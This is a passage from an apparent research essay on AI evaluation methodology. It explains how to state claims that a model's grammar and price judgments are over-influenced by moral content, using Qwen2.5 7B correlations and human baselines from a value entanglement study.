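A representative panel at 0.30 would be the worst reference for both tasks, because matching it would build the panel's bias into the corrections and the payments. People with a stake in the insurance claim would disagree about the price for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A set of panels would show a range of opinions but wouldn't determine what the insurer owes. Linguists and appraisers would do better if they checked sentences against agreed rules and watches against sale records instead of giving overall impressions, though the rules and records would then be the real standard.

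Sorensen and colleagues also see less need for pluralism where there is a single correct objective, but they define a correct answer as one that people can conclusively verify or that an overwhelming majority would accept. These two conditions can conflict if most people share a bias. For crime reports and insurance claims, verification should take priority over majority agreement.

### How to state an over-influence claim

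A claim of over-influence should identify the items, the population, the question, the reference value with its margin of error, and the purpose of the comparison. For the value entanglement study, these would be:

| | Grammar | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Item set | 17 deeds, each in four versions with different numbers of errors | The same 17 deeds, each with four background objects at different prices |
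| Population | Native English speakers recruited through Prolific, in two groups of 67 | No human panel |
| Question | How grammatical is the sentence, considering the number of errors? | How valuable is the purchasable good in the sentence? |
| Reference value | Human correlation of 0.05, with a 95% interval from about -0.19 to 0.29 if the sentences are independent | Zero correlation with moral ratings, a fixed standard with no interval |
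| Purpose | To find out whether models differ from these speakers | To find out whether an irrelevant deed affects estimates of price |

An evaluator could then state the grammar claim for Qwen2.5 7B as a correlation of 0.46 between its moral and grammar ratings on these sentences, significantly above the 0.05 for this group of English speakers. To help someone choose an editing tool, the evaluator would also need to report how often the model changed correct sentences.

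The price claim should leave out "relative to human norms" until someone collects those norms. The claim could instead be that Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings, although the objects' prices were almost unrelated to the deeds. Under the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, researchers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and those who have one should describe the resources participants could use. For a future price panel, the description should include whether people could look up the objects online, since a panel with a search engine would probably give estimates much closer to the shop prices.
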